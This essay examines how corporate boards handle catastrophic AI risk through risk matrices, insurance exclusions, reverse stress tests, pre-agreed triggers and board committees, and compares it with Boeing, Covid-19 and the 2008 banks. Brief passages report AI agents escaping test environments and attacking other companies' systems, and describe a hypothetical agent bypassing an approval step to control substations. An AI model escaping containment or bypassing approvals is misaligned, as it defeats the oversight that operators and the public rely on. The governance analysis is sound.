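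Cox also proved that a matrix agrees with the underlying numbers only if its designer follows certain rules, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for non-mathematicians. These rules require every cell in the lowest-likelihood column to be green, including the cell for the worst disasters. The column runs down to a probability of zero, so each of its cells contains some risks of almost zero size, and it can't be red if every red risk is meant to be larger than every green one. Some companies still colour the worst-disaster cell red so that they pay attention to disasters whatever their probability. That is sensible, but the colour no longer shows how large the risk is.

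Practitioners mostly accept the mathematics and defend how people use risk matrices. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, brings some consistency to priorities and starts a discussion that can be worth more than the rating. He concedes that inexperienced or biased users, or people with an agenda, can get misleading ratings. Elsewhere he complains that critics study the matrix without the inputs people bring to it, and compares this to judging a drug by the dose that kills laboratory animals.

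This is a reasonable defence for risks that the people in the room know well. A plant manager who has seen forty pump failures will correct a silly score. Nobody has that experience with an AI catastrophe, and the board sees the score but not the workshop discussion. The risk software vendor Wolters Kluwer has published a more useful approach for this case, which is to stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, map out how an accident could happen, and check that the critical controls are adequate and reliable. The electricity company could do that for its AI agent without agreeing on any probability.

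### Horizon, base rate and control

Better scoring would not fix the short time horizon of most registers, which usually look one to three years ahead, in line with budgets and business plans. Rare events look negligible over such a short period. An event with a 0.5% chance of happening each year has about a 1.5% chance of happening within three years, 5% within ten and 14% within thirty. If the company applied its likelihood bands to thirty years, the catastrophe would score 3 × 5 = 15, the same as the moderate failure, which would be almost certain over that period.

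That calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk from AI probably changes over time. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, within even a short planning period. A board that left transformative AI off its register in 2022 because it seemed decades away would need a different reason to leave it off now.

Likelihood scores are normally based on how often similar events have happened in the past (the base rate), but no AI catastrophe has happened. Their absence so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of catastrophe had been 50% in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, there would have been a one-in-sixteen chance of avoiding one. Ruling out a yearly chance of 0.5% with 95% confidence would take about 600 years without a catastrophe.

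The losses on record are of a different kind. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only use AI barely appear. Even these ordinary losses vary too much in size to give a useful average. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares cases of false AI content and copyright claims against developers, with amounts ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

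Near misses could partly fill the gap in the data, as they do in aviation. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without instruction. These incidents aren't enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but they make it hard to defend a likelihood score of 1 on the grounds that nothing similar has happened.

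The controls field causes trouble mainly for companies that only use AI. A retailer cannot stop somebody else's model from escaping human control. Its risk manager can leave the field blank, which looks negligent, or write "monitor developments", which is not a control. Deleting the entry is easier, and the manager can fairly argue that a register is for risks the company can manage. An AI developer cannot make that argument, because it can test its models, restrict access to them or withhold them.

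### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

Risk managers choose among four standard responses, and none works well for an AI catastrophe.

| Response | A company that uses AI | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | It can keep AI out of critical systems, but not avoid a disaster that starts elsewhere | It can decline to train or release a model, though a rival may go ahead |
| Reduce | It can limit what AI agents may do and keep manual back-ups | It can test models, add safeguards and protect them from theft |
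| Transfer | It can buy insurance, if the policy doesn't exclude AI | It can insure a small part of the possible loss |
| Accept | It often does so by default, without recording a decision | It accepts the risk on behalf of outsiders who had no say |

Risk transfer has changed the most since 2022. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they did not exclude AI, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard US policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code, so the exclusion would probably apply to the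 electricity company's agent if it runs on a language model.

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for several types of policy, including those that protect directors and officers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the exclusion removes cover for claims over a company's use of AI, its AI policies and procedures, and any breach of a legal duty in using AI. According to CSIS, the wording extends to "any actual or alleged use", so an allegation alone might trigger it. Delaware law does not let a company pay the damages its directors owe in a derivative suit, so directors rely on this insurance. Directors who ignore a score of 5 on a heat map may therefore take a gap in their own cover more seriously.

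By April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI damages, and more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year, CSIS reports. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. An executive who had helped write the standard exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to a Claims Journal article that Carrier Management republished in July 2026. Most policies still did not mention AI in September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A company's cover therefore depends on its own policy wording and renewal date, and a register entry that reads only "insured" may be out of date.

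Insurers have good reason to be wary of AI, because insurance works by pooling losses that are mostly independent, such as warehouse fires. A defect in a widely used AI model could hit all of the customers at once. An executive at the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, said insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three outright, including those on the largest possible loss and the insurer's ability to see what the customer is doing.

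John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", and noted that there had been very few claims so far, as Saini reported. A colleague doubted that AI had created any wholly new type of risk but was open to the possibility. Brokers earn money by placing cover, so they have a reason to oppose exclusions, but Doyle's point about claims is fair. The exclusions are a response to lawsuits and missing data, and they are not evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe.

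Developers can transfer very little of this risk to insurers. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, which is 0.6% of the $50 billion loss in the example. Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that set aside a company's own money but leave the risk inside the group. Developers also pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions for some intellectual property claims, and CSIS found that other developers offer comparable terms. Under such terms, an electricity company that paid $2 million a year for a model could recover at most $2 million from the developer after a regional blackout.

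The US government has backed insurance for comparable risks, covering nuclear plants since 1957 and terrorism since 2002, and CSIS proposes a similar scheme for AI losses that hit many companies at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, partly because insurers would then inspect their safety work. The US has no such scheme, so most companies have to accept the risk. They could still prepare for it, for example with a scenario exercise, but nobody has a reason to organise one when the register lists the risk under "accept".

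### What outsiders can see

Private registers are confidential, so outsiders have to work from the few that organisations publish and from companies' descriptions of their own process.

The UK government's National Risk Register shows that a risk matrix can give weight to rare disasters. Its 2023 edition set the lowest likelihood band below 0.2% and the highest above 25%, and assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years. The catastrophe with a 0.5% chance each year has about a 2.5% chance over five years, which would put it in the middle of that scale. The company's bands group together everything below 1% a year, but the government needs to distinguish between rare events because it plans for pandemics and large power failures. The 2023 register still treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that it described but did not score.

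UK companies publish a shortened version of their registers in their annual reports. A typical one lists about a dozen principal risks, each with a description, the company's response and an arrow showing whether the risk has risen or fallen. Emerging risks usually get a sentence or two and no score. A board that lists transformative AI there may not assign it an owner or set a threshold for reclassifying it, so it can stay "emerging" for years.

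Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, offers a glimpse of private risk registers. According to CSIS, the boards of the firms that run its underwriting syndicates rate AI second only to geopolitical risk. This shows that AI is on their registers and that their boards consider it, but not what they mean by AI. For an insurer, the obvious worry is a surge in claims.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted to the OECD in April 2025, is unusually direct for a developer about how it handles risks. OpenAI said it records risks in a register or similar software, gives each an accountable owner and tracks it "through to resolution". It rates likelihood and potential impact, and sorts risks into those it can accept, those that need mitigation and those above its tolerance, which require redesign, escalation or avoidance. Impact includes harm to users and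 the public as well as to OpenAI, a broader measure than companies ordinarily use. On paper, this process meets the first three of the five tests for registering a risk.

The report gives no numerical thresholds or example entries. It says that risks go to executives and the board, but this appears in a passage about security vulnerabilities. It also says more generally that a board committee oversees the company's risk management decisions. Tracking a risk until it is resolved suits a software flaw better than a catastrophic risk, which lasts as long as the company keeps building stronger models.

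OpenAI described a separate system for the most dangerous capabilities, which doesn't require anyone to estimate the yearly chance of a disaster. Its safety framework bases requirements on what a model can do in tests. A model that reaches a "High" level of capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before further development. This is a better design for rare catastrophes than a five-by-five matrix, provided that the tests detect the capability and the company follows its own rule. An ordinary company could do something similar, for instance by requiring board approval before any AI agent can control physical equipment.

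### How AI ranks over short and long horizons

Surveys of risk professionals give a rough idea of what might be on companies' private risk registers. Allianz (2026), an insurer, asked 3,338 risk management experts about companies' main concerns for the year ahead, and AI came second, behind cyber incidents. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) surveyed over 1,300 experts about risks to the world over three periods. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), a survey for another insurer, found that AI had become experts' top concern. Climate change ranked first in Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), which covered the next five to ten years.

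| Survey | Period | Rank of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz | Year ahead | 2nd, up from 10th |
| World Economic Forum | 2026 | 8th |
| World Economic Forum | Two years | 30th |
| World Economic Forum | Ten years | 5th, up from 6th |
| Ipsos | Five to ten years | 1st among experts |

The World Economic Forum's ranking for 2026 isn't directly comparable with its rankings for longer periods, because respondents answered different questions. For 2026, they chose a single top risk, and 4% chose AI, so a few answers could have moved it several places. For the longer periods, they rated how severe each risk would be, and AI ranked 5th over ten years but 30th over two. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as fairly distant, or count it under nearer risks such as disinformation and war. A company whose register looks two years ahead could cite the two-year ranking as a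 reason to leave AI out.

The Forum's list had no separate entry for AI until its 2024 edition, which ranked it 29th over a two-year horizon and 6th over ten years. Those rankings have hardly changed since, despite major progress in AI. AI's jump in the Allianz ranking happened in a single year, and Allianz links it to companies building AI into their core operations. Its respondents are probably thinking of failures, lawsuits and security breaches at their own firms, so AI could rank second even if none of them considered a catastrophe.

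All of these rankings also change with the news. In a survey of 1,300 people across 155 countries, the United Nations found that concern about AI and other frontier technologies had risen sharply. Six years after Covid-19, concern about new pandemics and other biological risks had fallen more than concern about any other risk, although the passage of time does little to make another pandemic less likely.

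## What governance guidance tells boards to do about AI

Directors have many handbooks, standards and question lists on AI to draw on, most published since 2022. These would help a board deal with a biased hiring tool or a data leak, but few mention catastrophe. The clearest passage on catastrophe, in a US government framework, does not specify which directors or staff should act.

### Handbooks and standards

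The National Association of Corporate Directors, the main US membership body for directors, published *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom* in October 2024. It recommends that boards align technology with the company's values, decide which committee oversees what, define who may approve which decisions, assess their own knowledge, agree on metrics and set aside time for exploratory discussion. Exploratory discussion is probably the most useful of these for transformative AI, because subjects that don't require a decision rarely get onto an agenda. None of the ten recommendations mentions a catastrophe. A 2025 supplement to the association's cybersecurity handbook covers AI more narrowly, as a tool for attackers and defenders.

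Many US companies base their enterprise risk management on a 2017 framework from COSO, a body set up by five accounting and finance associations. The framework makes the board responsible for overseeing risk and managers responsible for identifying, rating and ranking it. COSO's 2021 guide to applying the framework to AI focuses on ordinary failures, such as biased or unreliable results. But the framework suggests that, besides likelihood and impact, managers can rank risks by how fast they would strike, how long their effects would last and whether the company could recover. An AI catastrophe would rank as severe on all three, though a typical risk register has no fields for them.

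The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the same definition of risk as Quinn and colleagues, which tends to leave out harm to outsiders. Its 2023 standard for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001, partly corrects this by requiring companies that want a certificate to assess what their AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society. The electricity company in the earlier example would have to write down what a regional blackout would mean for other utilities' customers. However, the standard gives this work to top management and lets the company set its own criteria. A separate ISO standard from 2022 makes boards accountable for how the organisation uses AI, but it doesn't discuss catastrophe at any length.

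The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, goes furthest in addressing severe risks. It includes harm to the global financial system and the environment among AI risks. It advises companies to safely stop developing and deploying a system when "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. The framework is voluntary. It includes the board among those responsible for governance but assigns decisions about AI risk to executives, and it doesn't specify who decides that a risk has become catastrophic.

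NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI lists twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems because it covers only risks with existing evidence. That rule was defensible for a technical document in 2024, but a board that copied the list into its risk register would have had no entry for loss of control when AI agents began escaping their test environments.

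The large accounting firms publish question lists for directors every year. On AI, they mostly ask where the company uses it, what the company earns from it, who is accountable, and whether controls and data protection have kept up with its use. These are good questions for a company that uses AI, but a director could get satisfactory answers to all of them without hearing about any outcome that would destroy the company.

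### Starting from failure

In a scenario exercise, directors assume that an event has happened and work through what they would do, hour by hour or month by month. They do not have to agree on how likely the event is. The weakness of these exercises is that managers tend to pick an event they already know the company can survive.

A reverse stress test removes that choice by starting from the company's failure and working back to what could cause it. UK regulators have required banks and insurers to run these tests since 2010. The electricity company could run one in an afternoon:

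1. Directors define failure. Here, the region loses power for five days and the company loses its licence.
2. Engineers work out what would have to happen first. The AI agent would have to send harmful commands to several substations, the approval step would have to fail, and the company would have to lack the crews to restore power by hand.
3. They check which of these conditions already hold. The agent has access to the substations, and the engineer has seen it bypass an approval step.
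4. The board decides which remaining condition to secure, perhaps by paying for more crews, or removes one that already holds by cutting off the agent's access.

The directors only have to notice that two of the three conditions are already in place, and nobody has to rate the likelihood as a 1 or a 2.

The method also works for obsolescence. Suppose a consulting firm earns $100 million a year and has $60 million of fixed costs and $30 million of costs that vary with revenue. Each dollar of lost revenue reduces profit by 70 cents, so the firm's $10 million profit disappears if revenue falls by about 14%, or a seventh. The board can then ask how quickly AI could do a seventh of the firm's work, which is easier to discuss than when transformative AI will arrive.

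An AI developer has to define failure more broadly than bankruptcy, because directors who start only from bankruptcy will miss any disaster that kills people but leaves the company solvent. They could instead start from the harms in California's SB 53, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, and work back to the decisions that would have allowed those harms.

Someone has to act on the results of a rehearsal. In 2016 the UK government rehearsed a flu pandemic and found that the country was not ready for a severe one. The government had completed only some of the resulting work when Covid-19 arrived.

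### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Because most boards meet about seven times a year, they need a rule for what happens between meetings. An early-warning trigger is an observable event that obliges managers to tell the board. A threshold goes further and commits the company to an action once something reaches a set level. These are examples of what boards could agree:

| Company | What happens | What the board has already decided |
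|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | The supplier's agent exceeds its permissions at any utility | Disconnect it within an hour and tell the committee chair the same day |
| Consulting firm | Clients move 5% of its work to AI within a quarter | The full board reviews the business plan within a month |
| AI developer | An agent gets out of a test environment | Stop similar tests and send the original incident report to the committee |
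| AI developer | A model shows a dangerous capability | Hold the release until the committee has seen the evidence |

Directors can agree on these rules before they face a launch date or an angry customer. A trigger that requires the original incident report also gives managers less chance to rewrite the warning. But the rules work only for dangers that somebody has thought to measure, and a company under pressure can redefine "dangerous capability" or move the threshold. A board could make that harder by requiring its own vote, with recorded reasons, for any change.

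### Paying for a delay

A rule that calls for a pause is of little use if the company can't afford one. Rohan Sharma, a US delegate to the international committee on AI standards, addresses this problem in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026). Sharma proposes that AI developers' boards settle three matters before a launch.

The company should first specify who has the authority to order a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. If someone overrides a pause, the company must name them and give their reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot proceed and explain the decision later.

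The finance chief should then model the financial effects of a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue, promises to customers, cash, forecasts given to investors, and pay. Sharma calls the 90 days a stress test, not a standard.

Finally, the board should require managers who bypass a safeguard to report it promptly to the responsible committee and correct the problem. It should also set clear consequences for unauthorised overrides.

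In a hypothetical example of the finances, a developer expects a new model to bring in $1.5 billion in its first 90 days and has already reserved the computing power to run it.

| | Launch on time | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the model | $1.5 billion | $0 |
| Reserved computing | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Refunds to customers | $0 | $0.1 billion |
| Cash left after 90 days | $2.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
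| Minimum cash its lenders require | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

The delay costs $1.6 billion and leaves the company $600 million short of the lenders' minimum. The company could afford a delay of at most 54 days, because refunds use up $100 million of its $1 billion cushion and lost revenue uses up the rest at $16.7 million a day. If a safety problem took longer than that to fix, the board would have to choose between breaking the company's loan terms and releasing a model it has doubts about.

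A board that learns this three months before launch has inexpensive options, such as arranging a $600 million credit line, negotiating later delivery dates or no longer tying bonuses to that quarter's revenue. Inexpensive options will probably be gone by the week of the launch.

Sharma's proposal would make the fifth test, whether a risk can change a decision, much easier to check, because a company either has the written authority and the money or it doesn't. The proposal is weaker on what happens if the problem remains after day 90, and funding a pause won't make a reluctant board use it. A rival may also release a similar model in the meantime, which would reduce the safety benefit of waiting and add to its cost.

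Sharma also advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice of material changes to the supplier's promised protections, a right to have problems fixed, and, where feasible, a right to leave. The electricity company would find its right to leave hard to use unless it could schedule repairs without the agent.

### Schuett's three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has made the most detailed case for applying ordinary corporate risk governance to AI developers. His paper *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*, first posted in 2022, adapts a model that banks and many other companies use to divide responsibility for risk. Research and product teams are responsible for the risks of what they build. Specialists in risk, safety and compliance advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their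 jobs and report directly to the board.

The direct reporting line from auditors to directors matters most for tail risks. At the electricity company, every person who shortened the engineer's warning reported to the chief executive. An internal auditor could have compared the board's summary with the original report and told directors what was missing.

Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that auditors could also give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that auditors slow work down, can come under the influence of senior managers, and are useful only if they can spot bad practice. This last limitation is serious at an AI developer because an auditor can confirm that staff ran every test in the safety framework without knowing whether the tests would detect a dangerous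 model. The people best able to judge that mostly work in the teams being audited.

Many banks had three lines of defence before the financial crisis, but a UK parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the system seemed to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had blurred, and the people meant to challenge traders lacked the status to do it. An AI developer could easily have the same problem if its safety staff have less standing than the researchers whose models earn its revenue.

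In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society what those developers should do, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 practices in the survey, including having a board risk committee and an internal audit team. This suggests that they didn't weigh the drawbacks very carefully. The researchers also chose whom to invite, which may have skewed the results.

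Schuett's ideas, or at least the banking practices behind them, have since spread. The EU's code of practice separates oversight, ownership, support and assurance for systemic risks, much as his scheme does. Sharma notes that Anthropic's filing describes a board safety and risk committee. Neither example proves Schuett's influence, since a lawyer or consultant from finance would have suggested much the same.

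### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent US request to AI developers' boards came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, but later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, so the name does not limit the Accord to superhuman systems.

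The text runs to fewer than 400 words, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Mascellino describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

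1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent board committee oversees this work, hears from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

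This is roughly the three lines of defence plus an outside auditor. Meta refused to sign the EU's code in 2025, so its acceptance of a similar structure is a real change, although no regulator enforces the Accord. The commitments cover several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but not the effects of transformative AI on the economy. They would help a warning reach directors without passing through the chief executive, but none of them gives the committee the power to stop a release.

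The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Under the reasoning in the SolarWinds case, breaking a voluntary pledge would not by itself support a claim against directors. But the committee, like SB 53's quarterly reports, could make it harder for directors to defend themselves by pleading ignorance.

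The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is softer, because the companies only "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by the January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A committee could therefore hold its first review a month after the company hired an auditor, before the auditor had found anything.

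The Accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not say who is qualified to assess a developer or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor could help design a company's safety controls and then approve them, or agree to an assessment that leaves out the largest risks. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the assessors' work. Her company sells AI assessments and would benefit from such rules, but the objection is sound. The same gap affects the board committee, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace any director who serves on it.

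*What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, written for the accounting firm EY by Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), advises boards to strengthen their governance of AI through "more active oversight". EY also sells assurance services.

Companies that only use AI have no duties under the Accord, but they could use the audits. Desai advises executives who buy AI to ask who did the assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it excluded. The electricity company's directors could ask whether the auditor tested what the supplier's agent does when it reaches an approval step.

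## What board records and filings showed before earlier disasters

Earlier disasters give some evidence of what boards do in practice, because courts and official inquiries later released board papers that normally stay confidential. The Covid-19 pandemic hit almost every company from outside, much as an AI catastrophe would hit a company that only uses AI. Boeing's two 737 MAX crashes involved a fault in its own product, so Boeing's position was closer to an AI developer's. The banks that failed in 2008 had helped cause the crisis that ruined them.

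A risk can be absent, generic or discounted in a company's records. It is absent if the papers never mention it. It is generic if they name it but don't explain how it would affect this company or what managers would do. It is discounted if someone gave a specific warning and people with authority gave it too little weight. A better reporting line can bring a missing warning to directors, but it does little about one they have already heard and dismissed.

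### Pandemic warnings before Covid-19

By 2018, the world had seen outbreaks of SARS, swine flu and Ebola since the start of the century, and the World Health Organization and Bill Gates had warned publicly that worse could come. Yet only 509 of 2,427 US annual reports filed that year (21%) used any of 18 pandemic-related terms in their risk factors, such as "pandemic", "infectious disease", "swine flu" or "health concerns". The count excludes healthcare and drug companies, which use such terms in their ordinary business. The word "pandemic" appeared in 12.6% of the reports, and no report mentioned a coronavirus.

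The list is fairly broad, so it could include a soft drinks company that mentions "health concerns" about sugar. It would also miss a company that described the same danger in other words. Neither problem seems large enough to change the overall finding.

Most of the warnings that did exist were generic. Morningstar (2020) found that companies usually mentioned pandemics in a boilerplate list of possible threats. The insurer CNO Financial used the word "pandemic" more often than any other company in the 2018 reports, but its section on disasters and pandemics was two paragraphs long and gave no specifics.

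Companies seem to have warned about the dangers they remembered. The four companies that used the terms most did most of their business in Asia, where SARS had done the most damage. About 75% of restaurant and hotel companies used at least one term, compared with about 30% of retailers and under 6% of oil companies. Oil shares fell by nearly 60% between 3 February and 23 March 2020, more than shares in any other industry, although a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia caused part of the fall.

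The correlation between the share of companies in an industry that warned and the industry's stock returns was slightly positive, at 0.137. If companies had understood their exposure, it should have been clearly negative, because the industries that warned most would have lost most. With fewer than 48 industries, a correlation this small is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the warnings did not predict which industries would suffer, though this doesn't show that they were misleading.

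Two other studies found more useful information in the filings. KLU's *COVID-19 Paper*, from a German logistics university, looked at companies that had disclosed the risk of an epidemic in annual reports filed in 2019. Their shares fell when the risk came true and rose on good news about it, so individual companies may have known something that industry averages don't show. *Firm-Level Risk Exposures and Stock Returns in the Wake of COVID-19*, by Davis, Hansen and Seminario-Amez, found that the full text of companies' pre-pandemic risk factors helped to explain which shares fell. Companies with high exposure to travel, traditional retail and aircraft production did badly. Many companies had described what would hurt them without naming a pandemic as a possible cause.

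None of this research measured preparation. A falling share price shows that a company was exposed, but not whether it had spare cash, a second supplier or a plan for closing its offices. A company could also list pandemics every year without preparing for them, or prepare well without telling investors. The club that runs the Wimbledon tennis tournament reportedly paid around $2 million a year for pandemic insurance after SARS, and received about $141 million when it cancelled the 2020 event. A search of annual reports would not have found this insurance, though buying it would pass the fifth test for registering a risk because the risk changed a decision.

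Once the virus arrived, companies quickly began mentioning it in their filings. Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *The Spread of COVID-19 Disclosures*, searched the filings of 3,644 listed US companies and found that 99.6% had mentioned it by the end of May 2020. Moderna did so on 22 January because it was developing a vaccine, and Starbucks on 28 January because of its shops in China. This search covered more types of filing than the one that produced the 21% figure and used different keywords, so the two percentages aren't exactly comparable. Still, when nearly every company mentions a risk, it may show only that the risk has already happened.

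### Boeing's board and aircraft safety

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. On 10 March 2019, the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157 people.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors and obtained more than 630,000 pages of company documents. In September 2021 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn let the main claim proceed in *In re Boeing*, on much the same reasoning as *Marchand*. Her opinion gives an unusually detailed account of what a large company's board had in front of it:

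- **Committees.** No board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk, but its charter did not mention safety and it concentrated on financial risks.
- **Agendas.** Safety was not a regular item at board meetings. When directors discussed the 737 MAX during its development, they mostly discussed the production schedule and the aircraft's commercial prospects.
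- **Reports.** Managers had their own safety review process, but it had no link to the board, and employees' safety complaints had no regular route to directors either.

Boeing's directors received plenty of information about the 737 MAX as a product but very little about whether it might crash. This gap is more serious than a missing word in an annual report, because Boeing made aircraft and some of its staff knew about problems with the software.

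The record shows a different failure after the Lion Air crash, when directors knew that a new aircraft had crashed and press reports soon described the role of MCAS. The board held its first call about the crash 25 days later, on 23 November, and attendance was optional. The chief executive assured directors that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019 they postponed an internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs. They did not discuss grounding the fleet until after the second crash, more than four months after the first.

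In December 2018, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Boeing's board had never asked for such an estimate, but even with one, the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Zurn was deciding whether the case could continue, so she had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations and draw reasonable inferences in their favour. She inferred that if information that would have helped the directors was missing from Boeing's documents, it "does not exist". The law firm Weil (2021) pointed out that the decision was based on what the board did not do, "or at least did not document doing". Directors may have had conversations that nobody wrote down. A committee charter that omits safety is stronger evidence than a gap in the records, because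 companies write charters deliberately.

The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the shareholders, called it the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in Delaware. Fox Business reported in *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit* that people familiar with the negotiations did not expect the directors to admit wrongdoing.

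Boeing had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019. The settlement requires Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer and chief compliance officer to report to that committee. Boeing also agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep the roles of chair and chief executive separate. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* reports that one more director with that experience was due to join within a year.

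The most useful change for handling a warning like the electricity company's was a five-year ombudsperson programme for staff who raise safety concerns. Although the ombudsperson reports to a Boeing executive, the settlement terms, quoted by Ombuds Blog (2021), also provide for a meeting with the safety committee at least once a year without management present. The ombudsperson may contact the committee at any other time if managers are not dealing adequately with a problem.

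Boeing's new committee and reporting lines were not enough to prevent further problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May the Department of Justice determined that Boeing had breached an earlier agreement over the 737 MAX by failing to run an adequate compliance and ethics programme. One failing was that Boeing had not sufficiently integrated this programme with its safety and quality programme. Nobody can tell how Boeing would have performed without the reforms.

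### Bank boards before 2008

Banks had far more extensive systems for overseeing risk than Boeing had for safety. They employed risk managers, set limits on losses and sent regular reports to board committees. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) examined why these systems had worked so badly. The group, made up of bank supervisors from seven countries, asked 20 large financial institutions to assess themselves and then interviewed 15 of them.

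Several senior managers admitted that their firms had taken larger risks than their boards realised. Supervisors rarely saw a bank give its board a robust measure of the bank's exposure, the capital it would need to maintain after a loss of that size, and the steps managers could take to restore its capital. Without all three, a director could learn that a large loss was possible but not whether the bank would survive it.

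The models made extreme losses look unlikely. Many firms acknowledged that a measure based on market movements over a short period did not generate losses extreme enough for setting capital. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a crash has a one-in-thirty chance of happening each year, the chance that three years of data contain no crash is

(29/30)³ ≈ 0.90.

A bank using those three years would usually conclude that its markets were calm. The short horizon of a risk register is a similar fault, but here the fault was in a sophisticated model that few directors could question.

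Stress tests should have corrected this, because they estimate the losses a severe event would cause. Banks told the supervisors in 2009 that managers now strongly supported better stress testing, which the supervisors called "a reversal of past experiences". Most banks still could not easily run regular, robust tests across the whole firm. Employees who brought in revenue had also clearly outranked those who controlled risk, and many banks had based bonuses on revenue with little adjustment for the risk taken to earn it.

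For years, Lehman Brothers left its commercial property and private equity investments, which were among its riskiest, out of its stress tests, according to the 2010 report by Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed in its bankruptcy. When staff included them in a test in mid-2008, the maximum loss came to $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from those investments. Nobody gave that result to senior management or the board.

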